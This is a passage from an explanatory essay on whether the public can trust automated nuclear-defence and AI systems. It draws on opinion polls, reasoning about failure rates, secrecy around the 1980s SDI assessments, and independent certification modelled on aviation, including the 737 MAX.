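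The poll question closest to complete authority got more support than these results might suggest. Heartland Institute's *41% of Young Voters Support Giving Artificial Intelligence Sweeping Government Powers* (2025) reports that 35 per cent of 1,496 likely American voters aged 18 to 39 would support giving an advanced AI system control of all the world's largest militaries. But the question included the aim of reducing deaths in war and did not mention that the system might fail. The sample was also young, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from age and how much from the wording.

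People who would not trust a machine with this authority may not trust a single person with it either. In a 2025 survey of 1,500 Americans by UMass Amherst, 56 per cent of the general population wanted far stricter conditions for any nuclear launch than current policy sets. About a third of that group wanted someone besides the president to have oversight.

### Whether public trust follows reliability

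Public support can change when reliability does not. In 2025 Gallup found that 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39 per cent supported it. Support rose to 53 per cent if other countries developed them first, though that would not make American weapons more reliable. But a person could support a weapon they expect to be unreliable because they think having none would be worse, so support does not necessarily show trust.

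Quinnipiac (2026) asked people to suppose that AI had proved more accurate than humans at reading medical scans. Even so, 81 per cent preferred a combination of AI and a human, 14 per cent wanted only a human and 3 per cent only AI. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, saw this as a lack of trust in AI, but it could also be a sensible preference. If AI misses 5 per cent of tumours and a doctor misses 10 per cent, and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 0.5 per cent, though they will probably raise more false alarms.

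In a better test, researchers would tell half the respondents that a defence system makes a wrong decision once in 100 alarms, and the other half that it does so once in 10,000. If both groups gave the same answers, their trust would not depend on reliability, at least at those rates.

A single visible failure can reduce trust a little or almost completely, depending on what the trust was based on. Suppose an observer starts by considering every failure rate equally plausible. After ten years without a failure, the observer would expect 0.1 failures a year. If there had been one failure in those ten years, the estimate would be 0.2. But suppose instead that the observer trusted the system because they were 99 per cent sure the software contained no dangerous bug. If the system then ordered a launch by mistake, even in a trial with the weapons disconnected, it would disprove that belief. The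 observer would be right to lose nearly all confidence until engineers had found the bug and made a new case for the software.

Concealing a failure can make the loss of trust worse. In October 2023 a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a San Francisco company, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Three weeks later California suspended the company's permit to operate without drivers. State officials said, among other things, that Cruise had not initially shown them the part of the video that showed the dragging. Cruise disputed this.

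In peacetime, the public would see false alarms but not whether the system would fail to respond to a real attack. An owner who wanted to keep the public's trust would therefore have a reason to make the system less sensitive. People might then trust it more even though it had become more likely to miss a real attack.

### What secrecy does to confidence

The public could not read all of the 1988 report. The Office of Technology Assessment delivered a classified version in August 1987, then spent months working with the SDI organisation on a version that both considered safe to publish. The Defense Department still refused to release the last three chapters, which dealt with Soviet countermeasures and attacks on the shield itself. The Office published their main conclusions without the supporting analysis. It complained that potential enemies already had the information being withheld, and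 that the decision stifled public debate.

Parnas's argument depended heavily on what an enemy might do, so secrecy deprived readers of some of the evidence they most needed. But secrecy about a defence system can be justified. Cryptographers publish their methods so that others can look for weaknesses, because the security of a message depends on a secret key that its owner can easily change. A defence system has no such key, and an enemy who learned how it recognised decoys could design better decoys. Publishing the details might therefore help outsiders judge the system but make it less reliable.

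Letting outside experts with security clearances examine the system would help, but the public would still have to take their word for it. In an earlier dispute, Warner (1984) argued in *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* that a paper the Office had published on beam weapons in space contained errors and had revealed secret information. According to Warner, the Pentagon was reluctant to ask for an FBI investigation, partly because it would have had to identify the sensitive passages in public. Readers without a clearance therefore had little chance of judging for themselves whether the paper had revealed any secrets.

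### Certification by an independent body

Airline passengers do not need to understand flight software, because aviation regulators check that manufacturers have developed it properly. For the most critical software, the usual standard sets 71 objectives, such as tracing each requirement to the code and testing the result. Someone other than the developer must check 30 of them. The standard gives no failure rate for software that meets all 71. The main reason to trust the process is that airliners approved under it have flown safely for many years.

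With certification, people therefore have to decide whether to trust the certifier rather than the software. A new body that certified defence systems would have no record of success, and no safe way to build one for nuclear war. The Office remarked that nobody would license a pilot who had spent many hours in a simulator but had never flown an aircraft. Certifying a defence system that had been used only in simulated wars would be similar to licensing that pilot.

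Inspectors could certify that the hardware keeps working when parts fail, that the proofs are sound and cover the code in use, and that the system cannot order a launch in training mode. They could also hire a separate team to attack the system without telling its designers what to expect. But they could not honestly certify that the system would recognise everything a real enemy might do.

A certifier would also need independence, expertise and the power to refuse approval. American regulators let Boeing's own staff do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX airliner. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. Several foreign regulators grounded the aircraft before the Americans did. Expertise may also be scarce. One person in IST's survey thought policymakers depended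 on industry and had "no independent capacity for evaluation".

The public might not trust a government certifier. About eight in ten Americans think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. But in a May survey of 2,064 adults, reported in CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), two-thirds thought that government policy probably or certainly would not ensure that people used AI appropriately. Companies could not simply certify themselves either, because people tended to doubt that AI companies would manage AI responsibly on their own, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a September survey of 2,051 adults. A certifier might earn more trust if supporters and critics of the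 system each chose some of its members. Warner had complained that the Office filled a workshop on weapons in space mostly with critics of SDI.

Finally, aviation regulators can withdraw a certificate. When they grounded the 737 MAX, airlines lost money but passengers could fly on other aircraft. A country that suspended its only defence system would have no defence unless human commanders could take over at once. It would have to keep those commanders trained and equipped for as long as the system was in service, even if they never had to make a decision.
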